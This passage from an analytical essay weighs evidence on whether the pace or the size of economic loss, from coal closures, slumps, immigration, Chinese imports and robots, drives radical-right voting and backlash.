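In the best statistical test, coalfields differ less from other places than these results suggest. Abreu and Jones (2021), in *The Shadow of the Pithead*, used survey data from 2009 to 2019 to compare people in former mining areas with similar people in equally poor areas that had never depended on coal. People in the mining areas had worse mental health, trusted strangers less, were less interested in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. They were slightly more likely to favour leaving the EU, but no more likely to support nationalist parties and less likely to vote for parties such as UKIP, a forerunner of Reform. On this evidence, the closures led more to withdrawal than to radicalization.

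The closures may have affected radical voting more than this research found. Abreu and Jones matched people partly on poverty and education, but the closures themselves made these places poorer, so the comparison leaves out any effect they had on voting through that poverty. The data also end before Reform's breakthrough. But Reform won control of Lincolnshire's county council in 2025 too, and hardly anyone there had ever mined coal.

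Germany's main radical-right party is the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), founded in 2013. In the federal election of February 2025 it won about 25% of the vote in Gelsenkirchen and 21% nationally, and it finished first in the city. In that September's local elections it won about 30% of the city's vote, and its candidate for mayor, Norbert Emmerich, lost the run-off by roughly two to one. He became a deputy mayor, but the council voted him out in July 2026 after accusations of racism over a video, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Rassistisches Video* (2026).

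Gelsenkirchen turned towards the radical right even though its miners had decades of protection, as we would expect if lasting loss causes backlash. Other Ruhr cities shifted less. The AfD did much worse in neighbouring Bochum, which closed its last pit in 1973 and has had a large university since the 1960s. Bochum has lost as much mining as Gelsenkirchen, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference, but what replaced the mines might.

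The AfD has also done well in western cities where coal mattered little. Tageblatt's *Salzgitter jetzt AfD-Hochburg im Westen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AfD became the strongest party in Salzgitter, a steel and car-making city in Lower Saxony, and that its candidate for mayor reached the run-off. Before the vote, ntv's *Kommunalwahlen in Niedersachsen werden zum Gradmesser* (2026) expected the crisis at Volkswagen to influence results across the state. Voters in Salzgitter may have been reacting to the fear of losing jobs soon, as may some voters in the Ruhr, where steelworks have been cutting jobs.

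Immigration also complicates the comparison. The Ruhr took in many refugees in the mid-2010s, as the AfD was growing, and cities with cheap empty housing, such as Gelsenkirchen, also drew poor migrants from Romania and Bulgaria. In Britain, LSE Business Review's *Unemployment, reliance on factory jobs and low income explain the Brexit vote* (2017) found a modest link between immigration from eastern Europe and support for UKIP between 1999 and 2014. But coalfields may have attracted fewer immigrants than other places. Abreu and Jones found that 97% of coalfield residents were born in the United Kingdom, compared with 90% elsewhere. Direct contact with newcomers is therefore unlikely to explain much of the coalfield vote, although national arguments about immigration might.

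Changes to welfare could also produce a delayed reaction. After 2010, the sickness benefits that had supported many former miners became harder to get. Abreu and Jones estimate that spending cuts cost each person in coalfield districts about £528 a year, £69 more than elsewhere. A voter in Barnsley might have been angrier about losing a benefit in 2013 than about a pit closing in 1991, though fewer people would have needed the benefit if the pit had stayed open or another employer had come. Many of these towns also lost factory jobs to Chinese imports, and researchers have linked import competition to the Brexit vote.

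Election results also depend on which parties voters can choose from. Before 2013, German voters had no lasting radical-right party to support in most elections, and in Britain the voting system made a vote for a small party look wasted. Anger over the closures could therefore have lasted for decades without showing up in election results, or it could have faded and given way to newer grievances. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need surveys that followed the same coalfield families from the 1980s onwards, but the survey Abreu and Jones used began in 2009.

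## Tests from economic growth, slumps and immigration

So much else had changed by the time voters in the British and German coalfields turned to the radical right that nobody could separate the effect of pace from the effect of size. Research on growth, slumps and immigration covers many more cases, and some studies measure how fast something changed separately from how much of it there was. These studies don't examine new technology directly, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

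### Rapid growth

Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, argued that fast economic growth was more likely to destabilize poor countries than to keep them peaceful. It moves many people up and down the social order, and he thought those who rose could cause as much trouble as those who fell. In the early 1960s the American government gave aid to poor countries partly because it believed that growth would prevent unrest.

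Suppose five families each earn 10 a year, and growth changes their incomes to 8, 8, 9, 11 and 24. The average has risen from 10 to 12, but three of the five families are poorer. The fourth earns more but has fallen behind the average, and may feel worse off. The fifth is rich and may resent an old elite that keeps it out of power. Growth also draws people away from their families, villages and castes and into cities. A 2006 essay on Olson in The American Interest quotes his remark that crowding people into cities can "make agitation cheaper".

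Much of this argument is about who gains and who loses rather than about speed, since a country could arrive at the same unequal incomes in fifty years as in ten. But speed matters to parts of it. To grow faster, a country usually has to invest more, which leaves its people less to consume in the meantime. Fast growth often brings inflation, and wages tend to lag behind prices. A country that has only just begun to industrialise also has no system of relief for the unemployed.

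Olson wanted American aid to promote slow, steady improvement instead. His examples included Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia between the wars, which had the strongest economy in central Europe and a very large Communist vote. The American Interest calls this use of examples haphazard, and points out that West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable. Olson himself thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone. He also expected his thesis to fit rich countries less well, because their institutions had already had to adapt to constant change. He expected it to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all, so it is a weak guide to how Americans will react to a new technology.

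### Change that outruns institutions

The political scientist Samuel Huntington took up Olson's argument and gave politics a larger role. In *Political Order and Political Decay*, the opening chapter of a book on developing countries, Huntington (1968) accepted that rich and well-schooled countries suffered less violence than poor ones. But he thought the process of becoming rich and well-schooled caused trouble, and summed this up as "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability".

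His explanation has three steps. Schools, cities and newspapers raise what people want, a process he called social mobilization, and the economy usually cannot satisfy those wants as quickly. Frustrated people who can't get ahead through business or a better job turn to politics. If parties, parliaments and officials are too weak to handle their demands, the result is disorder. He wrote the steps as ratios:

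- social frustration = social mobilization ÷ economic development
- political participation = social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities
- political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalization

Combining the equations makes instability equal to mobilization divided by the product of development, mobility opportunities and institutional strength. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to calculate with them, but none of them is a speed. By this formula, a country that doubled its schooling, income and institutional strength in ten years would be no less stable than one that took fifty, and speed does harm only when some things change faster than others, as in Polanyi's account of enclosure.

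Huntington also claimed that instability rises with the rate of modernization, and he cited correlations across countries as evidence. Across 66 countries, the share of children in primary school had a correlation of −0.84 with the frequency of revolutions, so countries with more schooling tended to have fewer revolutions. But across 70 countries, the growth of primary enrolment had a correlation of +0.61 with instability. An index that combined rates of change in schooling, diet, radio ownership and other indicators between 1935 and 1962 had a correlation of 0.65 with instability between 1955 and 1961.

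These correlations are weaker evidence for an effect of pace than they seem. A country where every child already attends primary school can't raise enrolment, so the fastest growth mostly happens where few children attended at first. The schooling figures may therefore show only that countries with little schooling had more revolutions. The index covers the same 27 years for every country, so using it can't separate speed from size any better than the regional studies of job loss can. Some of the change also came after the instability it was supposed to explain.

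The figures on economic growth mostly contradict Olson. Huntington reproduced data on deaths from domestic political violence in 53 countries between 1950 and 1962. The last column below combines his moderate and high violence categories, which together cover countries with 10 or more deaths per million people.

| Yearly growth in income per head | Countries | With 10 or more deaths per million |
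|---|---|---|
| 6% and over | 7 | 0 |
| 4–5.9% | 9 | 3 |
| 2–3.9% | 17 | 4 |
| 1–1.9% | 14 | 7 |
| Below 1% | 6 | 5 |

The countries that grew fastest had the least violence. Huntington replied that this comparison mixes rich countries, which were both calm and growing, with poor ones. Among the 34 countries with incomes below $500 a head, he found almost no correlation between growth and violence (−0.07). He concluded that faster growth goes with more instability only in the very poorest countries. Violence could have slowed growth in any of these countries, so the direction of cause is uncertain throughout the table.

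### Tilly's objection

The sociologist and historian Charles Tilly thought that both men had misidentified the cause of revolt. In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973), he objected that nearly all of Huntington's evidence compared different countries over a few recent years. Showing that pace matters would require following the same country through periods of faster and slower change. Tilly and his collaborators had done this for several European countries and found either no direct relationship or a negative one. In France after 1830, collective violence was generally lower when cities were growing quickly.

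Tilly also drew on Ted Gurr's analysis of about 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries and territories between 1961 and 1965. Like Huntington, Gurr first found the most conflict in countries that were poor but not the poorest. In his fuller analysis, the pace of industrialisation and urbanisation no longer helped explain conflict. The remaining factors included an illegitimate regime, discrimination, separatism, foreign support for dissidents and an illegal but active Communist party.

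Tilly argued that grievances are common but revolts are rare because discontented people can do little until they organise and gain joint control of resources such as money, labour, information or weapons. He thought a revolution also required a group to claim the government's power for itself, a large part of the population to back that claim, and the government to be unable or unwilling to suppress it. In his account, social change matters indirectly, by strengthening some groups and weakening others.

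He paid particular attention to groups that were losing an established place. Such groups tend to defend themselves by appealing to tradition and old agreements, as the Yorkshire croppers did in their petitions. His argument also fits the American telephone operators, who stayed quiet after losing their independent unions, and Britain's miners, who still had theirs and went on a long strike.

This argument has its own circularity, because after a revolt it is easy to say that the rebels were organised and the government weak. Tilly admitted that his list of conditions added little to his definition of a revolution, and that there was too little systematic evidence for a full test. His argument also does not entirely rule out an effect of pace. A trade that shrinks slowly may have time to organise, as New York's printers did, or may lose its members one by one until nobody is left to strike.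 Tilly gives no rule for predicting which will happen. But his evidence does count against the simple claim that societies revolt more the faster they change.

### When growth collapses

Another possibility is that growth is harmless until it stops. The political scientist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a sharp downturn follows a long period of improvement, because people still expect more as they begin to get less. Huntington lists such downturns before the French Revolution, in Russia during the First World War, and in Egypt and Cuba in the early 1950s. Olson thought Davies's idea was compatible with his own, since he was explaining why growth unsettles a society and Davies was explaining when revolution comes.

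The examples are all places that had revolutions or revolts, but many countries have had booms followed by busts without one. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing many countries year by year. In the best-known attempt, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They used rainfall as an instrumental variable for growth, since drought damages farming economies and no government can cause or prevent it. In their estimates, a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by half.

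Antonio Ciccone later challenged that result. Miguel and his colleagues had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next, and Ciccone showed that their finding depended on unusually wet years two years before the fighting. When rainfall then returned to normal, it counted as a sharp fall, even though there was no drought. With newer data, Ciccone found no link between rainfall and conflict. A high rate of change can simply mean that the starting point was unusual, so a researcher who uses only the rate may mistake an effect of the level for an effect of the rate.

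### Interwar slumps and the extreme right

*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) is the clearest attempt to compare a recent economic decline with an accumulated one. It covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939, and counts votes for Communists separately from votes for fascist and other far-right parties that wanted to overthrow the political system. These far-right parties won 1.2% of the vote in the average country in the last elections before the Depression, and 7.4% at their peak afterwards.

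They then asked whether the far-right vote depended on growth in the year before an election, or over the previous two or three years. They compared each country with itself, and allowed for differences between four periods of the interwar years. A negative number in the table means the far right did better where growth had been worse. The numbers come from a model designed for parties that often win no votes, so they can't be read directly as percentage points.

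| Growth measured over | All elections | Without Germany or elections under three years apart |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 13.6 (not significant) | −26.4 (not significant) |
| Two years | −27.1 (not significant) | −7.6 (not significant) |
| Three years | −79.0 (significant at 5%) | −57.6 (significant at 10%) |

Estimates by de Bromhead and colleagues suggest that a given fall in output won the extreme right more votes when it took three years than when it happened in one, the opposite of what we would expect if only pace mattered. The effect also held up over four and five years. They conclude that societies can usually weather even a large one-off shock, but that some people turn to extreme solutions when bad news continues. This is among the best statistical evidence that accumulated loss matters more than the latest fall.

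However, this only partly tests speed against size. The method treats an economy that shrank by 15% in one year and then stagnated the same as one that shrank by about 5% in each of three years, because their three-year totals match. Three years is also short compared with the decline of a trade or a coalfield. Without Germany, the estimates are so uncertain that the one-year and three-year effects could be equal.

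The effects were also modest. Three-year growth typically varied by about 12.7 percentage points, and a fall of that size added 1.75 points to the far-right vote where such parties already existed. In Germany, three-year growth fell from 18% in 1928 to minus 16% in 1932. In the model, that collapse added 4.7 points to the far-right vote, which actually rose by about 40 points.

A country's history strongly affected how its voters reacted to slumps. Slumps had almost no effect on the far-right vote in countries that had been democracies before 1914, but in other countries a collapse like Germany's would have added 7.8 points. Excluding Germany, the far-right vote rose after 1929 by about 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War and by 2.5 points elsewhere. Slumps had no measurable effect on the Communist vote, even though many people saw the Depression as a crisis of capitalism.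 Hardship may have created an opportunity for some parties, but other factors determined which party could use it.

These estimates all concern falls in national output. A labour-saving technology may eliminate an occupation while national output rises, and the estimates would then predict no far-right gain. They apply better to a town or region whose income falls for years, or to a country where job losses are so widespread that spending also collapses.

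### Financial crises

The type of slump may matter as much as its depth. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015; published version 2016) covers 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, though far-right parties could be classified only from 1919. In the five years after a banking crisis, those parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 10% of the vote to 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gains.

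Financial crises usually bring recessions, so Funke and colleagues compared them with recessions in which no banking system failed. Five years into an ordinary recession, the far right had gained about 8%, compared with 33% for a financial recession. Funke and colleagues also looked at other severe slumps, in which output per head fell faster than in the average financial recession, by 5.8% a year on average. Four years into these slumps, the far right had gained nothing. If the pace of decline were the main cause of radical voting, these slumps should have produced at least as much of it as financial recessions did.

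The contrast between financial crises and other severe slumps is less sharp than Funke and colleagues suggest. By the fifth year, the far right had gained about 12% after the other severe slumps, and the difference from financial crises was no longer statistically significant. Since 1950, the two fifth-year gains have been 29% and 36%, too close to tell apart. Between the wars, the far right gained after every kind of recession. Few severe slumps occurred without a banking crisis, so these estimates are very uncertain.

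Protest followed a similar pattern. The average number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year in the five years before a financial crisis to nearly 3 a year in the five years after it. Ordinary recessions had little effect, but there may be a milder, more general link between growth and unrest. De Bromhead and colleagues cite work by Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth, who found in most of their tests that unrest between 1919 and 2009 was higher when growth was lower.

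Funke and colleagues suggest that a banking crisis may provoke more backlash than another slump of equal depth because people treat an oil shock or a natural disaster as bad luck, but blame a crash on politicians and bankers, and then watch the government rescue the banks. They add that crises may also set debtors against creditors or raise inequality. They did not test these explanations. If blame is the reason, the backlash against new technology could depend on whether people can identify who is responsible. People in a mining town knew who had closed the pit, but few people can name who was responsible for the decline of typing.

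The political effects faded, with the far right's gains peaking around the fifth year and becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero after the eighth. This does not settle whether pace or size matters, because economies normally recover from a crisis within that time, and anger should then ease under either explanation. A crisis from which a country never recovered would be a better comparison. The coalfields, where many of the jobs never returned, are closer to that.

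### The rate and the level of immigration

Researchers can separate rate from level more cleanly with immigration, because a town with many immigrants may have had few recent arrivals, and most of the immigrants in a town with only a few may have come in the past year. Older theories held that hostility grows with the size of the minority, but Hopkins (2010) noted in *Politicized Places* that tests of this on recent immigration to the United States had given inconsistent results.

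Hopkins proposed that hostility to immigrants depends on their arriving suddenly while politicians and the media are talking about immigration as a threat. People often fail to notice gradual change around them, and even when they notice new neighbours, they may not see them as a political matter until the national debate prompts them to. He tested the idea with twelve surveys from 1992 to 2009 that recorded where each respondent lived. According to The Journalist's Resource, he also examined local ordinances against immigrants, which reflect policy responses rather than opinions. Both the surveys and the ordinances supported his idea. In British survey data from 2005, living near immigrants also affected attitudes mainly when immigration was already a prominent national issue.

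On this account, pace matters, but only under certain conditions. Fetzer's *The Effect of Anti-Immigration Elite Rhetoric on Ethnic Voting and Racial Violence* attributes a different theory to some scholars of group conflict, that a sudden influx of immigrants usually raises tension whatever politicians say.

In another study, the effect of the rate of change depended on the starting level. Newman, in *Acculturating Contexts and Anglo Opposition to Immigration in the United States*, combined national surveys with census data and found that growth in the local Hispanic population made white residents feel threatened where few Hispanics had lived before. Where many already lived, growth was associated with less opposition to immigration, according to Poliscidata's *Immigration's Impact on White Americans Varies with Hispanic Presence, Study Finds*. A rise from 1% to 3% of a town's population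 triples the group's share, while an equally fast rise in percentage points, from 30% to 32%, barely changes it. Familiarity might explain the difference, or the residents most hostile to newcomers might already have left the more mixed places.

The most direct test with votes did not find the expected backlash. In 2019 Seth Hill, Gregory Huber and Hopkins himself compared almost 32,000 precincts in seven American states between the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016. Donald Trump had made immigration central to his campaign, so the national rhetoric that Hopkins's theory requires was present. Precincts with larger recent increases in Hispanic or non-citizen residents did not shift towards Trump and, if anything, moved towards his opponent.

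Precinct totals can't show who changed their vote. New Hispanic voters may have added to the Democratic total while some of their neighbours switched to the Republicans. Hostile attitudes also don't necessarily change how someone votes, particularly someone who already voted Republican. But the result means that survey evidence that people feel threatened by rapid change is not evidence that their voting becomes more radical.

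Work on Western Europe again suggests that the combination of conditions matters. De Bromhead and colleagues describe research by Matt Golder on elections between 1970 and 2000, in which unemployment raised the vote for right-wing populists only where there were many immigrants. The *level* of immigration mattered in Golder's results, which fits poorly with the American emphasis on sudden change. Pia Knigge, however, found no such effect of unemployment.

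The analogy between immigration and technology is loose, because hostility to immigrants draws on race, language and national identity as well as jobs. But the part of Hopkins's argument about national debate may well apply to technology too. A worker whose office adopts new software over a few months may see it as an ordinary nuisance or as part of a threat to everyone's work, depending on what politicians and the press are saying at the time. The same pace of adoption could therefore provoke organised opposition in one year and little reaction in another.

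## Imports from China and industrial robots

Since the early 1990s, American factory workers have lost jobs to Chinese imports and, much more slowly, to industrial robots. Imports eliminated roughly one to two million manufacturing jobs in the seven years after 2000, while robots eliminated a few hundred thousand over about three decades. Economists have used the same kind of regional data to measure how each affected elections. Politicians campaigned for years against Chinese imports but hardly mentioned robots.

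### How fast the jobs went

China opened its economy to foreign trade and investment from 1992. Its share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 4.8% in 2000. Congress then gave Chinese goods permanent access to low American tariffs, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and by 2010 its share had reached 15.1%. Measured in percentage points per year, the share grew more than five times as fast in the 2000s as in the 1990s. The surge then ended, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) calculate in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that China's manufactured exports grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's between 2010 and 2018. Economists call the whole episode the China shock.

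Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay by the same three economists, puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs. These figures are inconsistent, because American manufacturing lost about 3.4 million jobs in those years, and a quarter of that is about 850,000. That is closer to the three economists' main 2013 estimate of 982,000, as reported in *You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from AEI, a free-market think tank.

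The United States had about 17.3 million factory jobs in 2000, so Chinese imports removed between 0.8% and 1.7% of them a year, depending on the estimate. Britain's underground miners lost 24% of their jobs a year after 1984, and natural attrition alone removed 4% a year in the worked example. The China shock was slow by comparison, but it hit some places much harder than others. AEI uses the 2013 estimates to compare two imaginary areas, each with 20,000 factory workers in 2000. One is more exposed to Chinese imports than 90% of the country, and the other is more exposed than only 10%. By 2007 the first would have about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the second, an extra loss of 2% a year.

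Robots spread more slowly. An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several tasks, such as welding, packing or assembly, without an operator. The United States had about 1.7 for every thousand workers in 2015. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that robots had eliminated about 400,000 US jobs by then, or roughly 15,000 a year. Chinese imports eliminated jobs ten to twenty times as fast, and two and a half to five times as many in total. If Chinese imports provoked more backlash, either the size or the speed of the job losses could explain it.

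### Places recovered, but workers did not

Autor and his colleagues measure exposure with the shift-share method explained earlier, taking each industry's rise in Chinese imports as a percentage of what Americans spent on its products in 1991. They compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Their instrumental variable is the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries.

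Autor and colleagues found that the more exposed zones still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge ended. They estimate that Chinese competition reduced the share of working-age people with a factory job by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the actual fall. Other work made up for little of the loss, 86% of which appeared as a fall in overall employment. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. The damage was worst in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries. Regions that specialised in coal show a similar pattern, with low employment more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980.

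Four years later, the same researchers and two co-authors could follow individual workers, and their findings changed. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus people* that the exposed areas more than made up for their lost jobs after 2010, but the people who had held those jobs did not recover. New workers, many of them young, female, Hispanic or born abroad, filled the new positions, which were mostly in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. About two-thirds of overall employment growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the pay range. The share of people in work stayed low because the population grew faster than the number of jobs.

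According to Equitable Growth, most of the original factory workers did not move and stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though their pay grew more slowly. A drop in the number of young people entering the industry accounts for 56% of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2019. Many factories closed, and the lowest-paid workers often lost their jobs for good. But much of the adjustment resembled the New York printers' agreement, which let older workers keep their jobs while younger people could not get them. The workforce shrank gradually over two decades, even though imports rose abruptly.

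Autor, Dorn and Hanson think that speed matters. In slides for a 2020 conference, they answer the objection that manufacturing would have declined anyway by claiming that "scale, speed, and localization of job loss determines its scarring effects". The research they cite shows that people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs earn less for many years, and lose more if it happens in a recession. That supports the claims about scale and poor local conditions, but it doesn't test whether the same number of layoffs would do less harm if employers spread them over a longer period.

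### Critics who find smaller losses

Several economists, whose work AEI collects, think Autor and his colleagues have overstated the number of jobs lost. Kirill Borusyak and two co-authors made two corrections to the original method and found an effect 55% smaller. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues classified factories by industry more accurately, which reduced the effect by 23%. When they compared only 1997 with 2007, both full economic census years, the effect was 58% smaller. They also found that gains outside manufacturing more than made up for the losses in the same areas.

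Two other studies suggest that the effect on factory jobs might even be positive. Two of the three estimates by Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei were positive, though all three were imprecise. Ildikó Magyari compared firms instead of places and found that firms facing more Chinese competition added more factory jobs, or cut fewer, than other firms, partly because cheaper imported parts lowered their costs. They may have added those jobs in other towns, so her result does not contradict the finding that exposed towns lost jobs.

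The evidence for the national totals is weaker than the evidence from regional comparisons. Exposed areas could have done worse than others whether imports hurt every area or hurt some and helped others. Autor and his colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that comparing regions does not show the effect on the whole country. AEI adds that if China had never joined the world economy, factories in Vietnam or elsewhere might have taken much of the same business.

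AEI concludes that the effects "hardly seem large enough to inspire a populist backlash" by themselves. But researchers measure the link between imports and votes directly, region by region, without using a national count of jobs. If fewer jobs disappeared than Autor estimates, either each lost job changed more votes or the imports affected voters in other ways, such as through lower pay, falling house prices or worse public services.

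Autor's 2013 paper combined the 1990s with the years from 2000 to 2007 and assumed that a given amount of imports had the same effect in both periods. When Jonathan Rothwell separated them, he found that the effect on factory jobs was 63% smaller than Autor's estimate in the earlier period and 21% smaller in the later one, according to AEI. By these figures, a given amount of imports eliminated about twice as many factory jobs in the years when imports were growing fastest. We would expect this if places can absorb only so much change each year. But other differences between the periods could also explain it. The American economy was booming in the late 1990s, so displaced workers could easily find other jobs, and China was selling different goods by the 2000s. The comparison also doesn't cover votes.

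### How exposed places voted

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares American counties and congressional districts with different exposure to Chinese imports. In presidential elections, each additional point of exposure between 2000 and 2008 raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.6 percentage points by 2008 and 1.7 by 2016. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 0.58 points more than one at the 25th, so the estimated difference in their Republican vote shares was about one point. Neither estimate is quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

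The effect on the House of Representatives was larger. Of two districts at those same percentiles of exposure, the more exposed one was 11.8 percentage points more likely to have elected a Republican by 2010, although the Republican share of the vote did not rise. Republicans gained votes in close districts and lost them in safe ones. Most of the Republican winners came from the party's conservative half, and moderate Democrats lost the most seats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were not a majority, exposure instead helped liberal Democrats at the expense of moderate ones. So the imports seem to have pushed voters away from the centre in both directions, rather than simply toward one party.

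The timing fits poorly with the view that backlash follows the pace of job loss. The biggest surge in imports came between 2001 and 2007, but exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The effect first appears in 2010, as the surge was ending, and lasts at least until 2016. If voters were responding to current losses, the effect should have faded by 2016. The pattern looks much more like a response to lasting damage. But the financial crisis and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, came just before the 2010 election, and either could explain the timing.

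Yi Che and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that counties with more exposure to Chinese imports moved towards the Democrats in House elections between 2002 and 2010, and that exposure hurt Republican presidential candidates from 1992 to 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that Che's presidential result comes from an earlier period and a single, very demanding calculation. The two teams partly agree on the House, where both found that Democrats did not lose votes overall. The claim that Chinese imports helped Republicans therefore depends more on who won seats and on the 2016 presidential vote.

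Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union is easier to compare across regions because everyone faced the same two choices. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found more support for Leave in regions where Chinese imports had grown most. They estimated that a region one standard deviation more exposed to these imports gave Leave about two percentage points more of the vote. People responded to the state of their region whether or not they had lost out themselves, which helps explain how a gradual loss of factory jobs, with few sudden dismissals, could still change many votes. Regions with more immigrants or more new arrivals did not have a higher Leave vote, except when the immigrants came from countries that had recently joined the EU.

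In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied elections in fifteen western European countries from 1988 to 2007. They used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrumental variable for each region's exposure to Chinese imports. In their summary of the published version (2018), they describe competition from China as a key cause of the growing vote for radical-right parties. Park's reanalysis, described earlier, makes this result less certain than the American and British ones.

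### The free trade agreement with Mexico

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The three governments phased in the cuts over as long as fifteen years, partly to give workers time to adjust. Over 300 economists signed a letter supporting the agreement. According to *The effect of free-trade agreements on local employment and politics* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2020), the economists dismissed fears of large job losses because Mexico's economy was small and the tariff cuts were gradual.

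Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, found large and lasting job losses in counties that depended on industries vulnerable to Mexican competition. In a preliminary draft from 2020, they estimated that by 2000 total employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen by about 5 to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter, or roughly 1% a year. People did not move away, and government help for workers displaced by trade reached only a tiny share of them.

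Exposed counties had traditionally voted for Democrats but turned against the party after President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, promoted the agreement. The 2021 version of the paper reports that by 2000 most of their votes in House elections went to Republicans. The shift was greater among white voters, especially men without a college degree, and among people with conservative views on social issues.

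Slowing a policy down may not prevent backlash. Phased tariff cuts did not prevent rapid job losses, because companies can close or move a factory as soon as they expect the tariff to end.

Voters who opposed free trade moved away from the Democrats wherever they lived, including in counties that lost few jobs, which weakens the idea that local job losses were the main cause of the political shift. These voters may have been angry at the decision itself and the party that made it. If so, the speed of the losses would matter less than having someone to blame.

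### From votes to tariffs

Unlike in most of the other cases, the government eventually reversed its policy on trade, and members of Congress moved first. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that representatives from districts more exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to vote for protectionist bills. According to Autor and colleagues, the effect was about twice as large where elections were close. *The Backlash of Globalization* (Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig, 2021) describes a wider shift towards protection among voters, parliaments and governments in 23 democracies since the mid-1990s.

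In 2018 and 2019 Donald Trump's first administration put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods. Joe Biden kept most of them, and in 2025 Trump's second administration raised tariffs on imports from almost every country. The tariffs on Chinese goods are a policy reversal in the sense used here, because the government withdrew access that Congress had granted in 2000.

The reversal came about eight years after the surge in imports ended. If the pace of loss had driven it, we would expect it in the 2000s, when Chinese imports were growing fastest. The delay suggests that anger lasted until a candidate was willing to use it. Before 2016 the leaders of both parties mostly supported trade agreements, so voters who wanted tariffs had few ways to say so in a presidential election.

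The tariffs seem to have satisfied voters without repairing the damage. Equitable Growth reports that the jobs Trump promised did not appear and consumer prices rose, but voters in places whose industries the tariffs protected were more likely to support him in 2020. In a 2019 poll, 37% of Republican voters agreed that tariffs hurt the United States more than China, and 80% still supported them. In their 2025 review, Autor and colleagues find little support for using tariffs to reduce regional joblessness. A government that gives in to a backlash may win votes without helping the people whose losses caused it.

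### Robots and the vote

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots influenced the 2016 presidential election. They estimated each commuting zone's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries in 2011 with each industry's growth in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. They then compared this exposure with the change in the Republican vote from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. In their preferred estimate, which controls for exposure to Chinese imports and compares only places within the same state, Trump gained 1.3 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

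The estimate depends heavily on the method. A simple comparison within states gives 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3. The 1.3 figure comes from an instrumental variable based partly on each zone's industries in 1980, because the industries of 2011 might reflect more recent troubles. A second instrument, based on how many robots European industries adopted, gives 6.8 points, but its margin of error is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. All three estimates are positive, so the link is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

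Gallego and Kurer point out that more than 70% of the robots in these data are used in the car industry, and they suggest reading robot studies as studies of car making. American car plants cluster around the Great Lakes, where Trump made some of his biggest gains. Anything else that made car towns turn to Trump in those four years could look like an effect of robots. Frey's team controlled for manufacturing employment and for the state, which removes only part of this problem.

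Frey and colleagues calculate that if robot exposure had grown by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the election. Autor's team calculated that halving the growth in exposure to Chinese imports would have flipped the same three states. Both may be right, because Trump won the three by a total of about 78,000 votes, and any influence that moved one voter in a hundred would have changed the result. The calculations are therefore little help in judging whether robots or imports mattered more.

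The best evidence from Europe comes from data on individuals. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in thirteen western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how automation has affected them, since they may already have lost a factory job and become a cleaner. The researchers therefore estimated which occupation each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots spread, and multiplied how easily machines could do that work by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country that year. People with higher scores were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after controlling for their views on immigration and tradition and for the effects of globalization.

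This measure is one of the few that directly include the speed of adoption. But a high score can come from a vulnerable occupation, a fast rollout or both, and the researchers did not set out to compare fast and slow rollouts that ended at the same level. Their results also suggest that comparing whole regions can miss much of the effect, because robots benefit some people and harm others in the same town.

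### Who lost and who gained from robots

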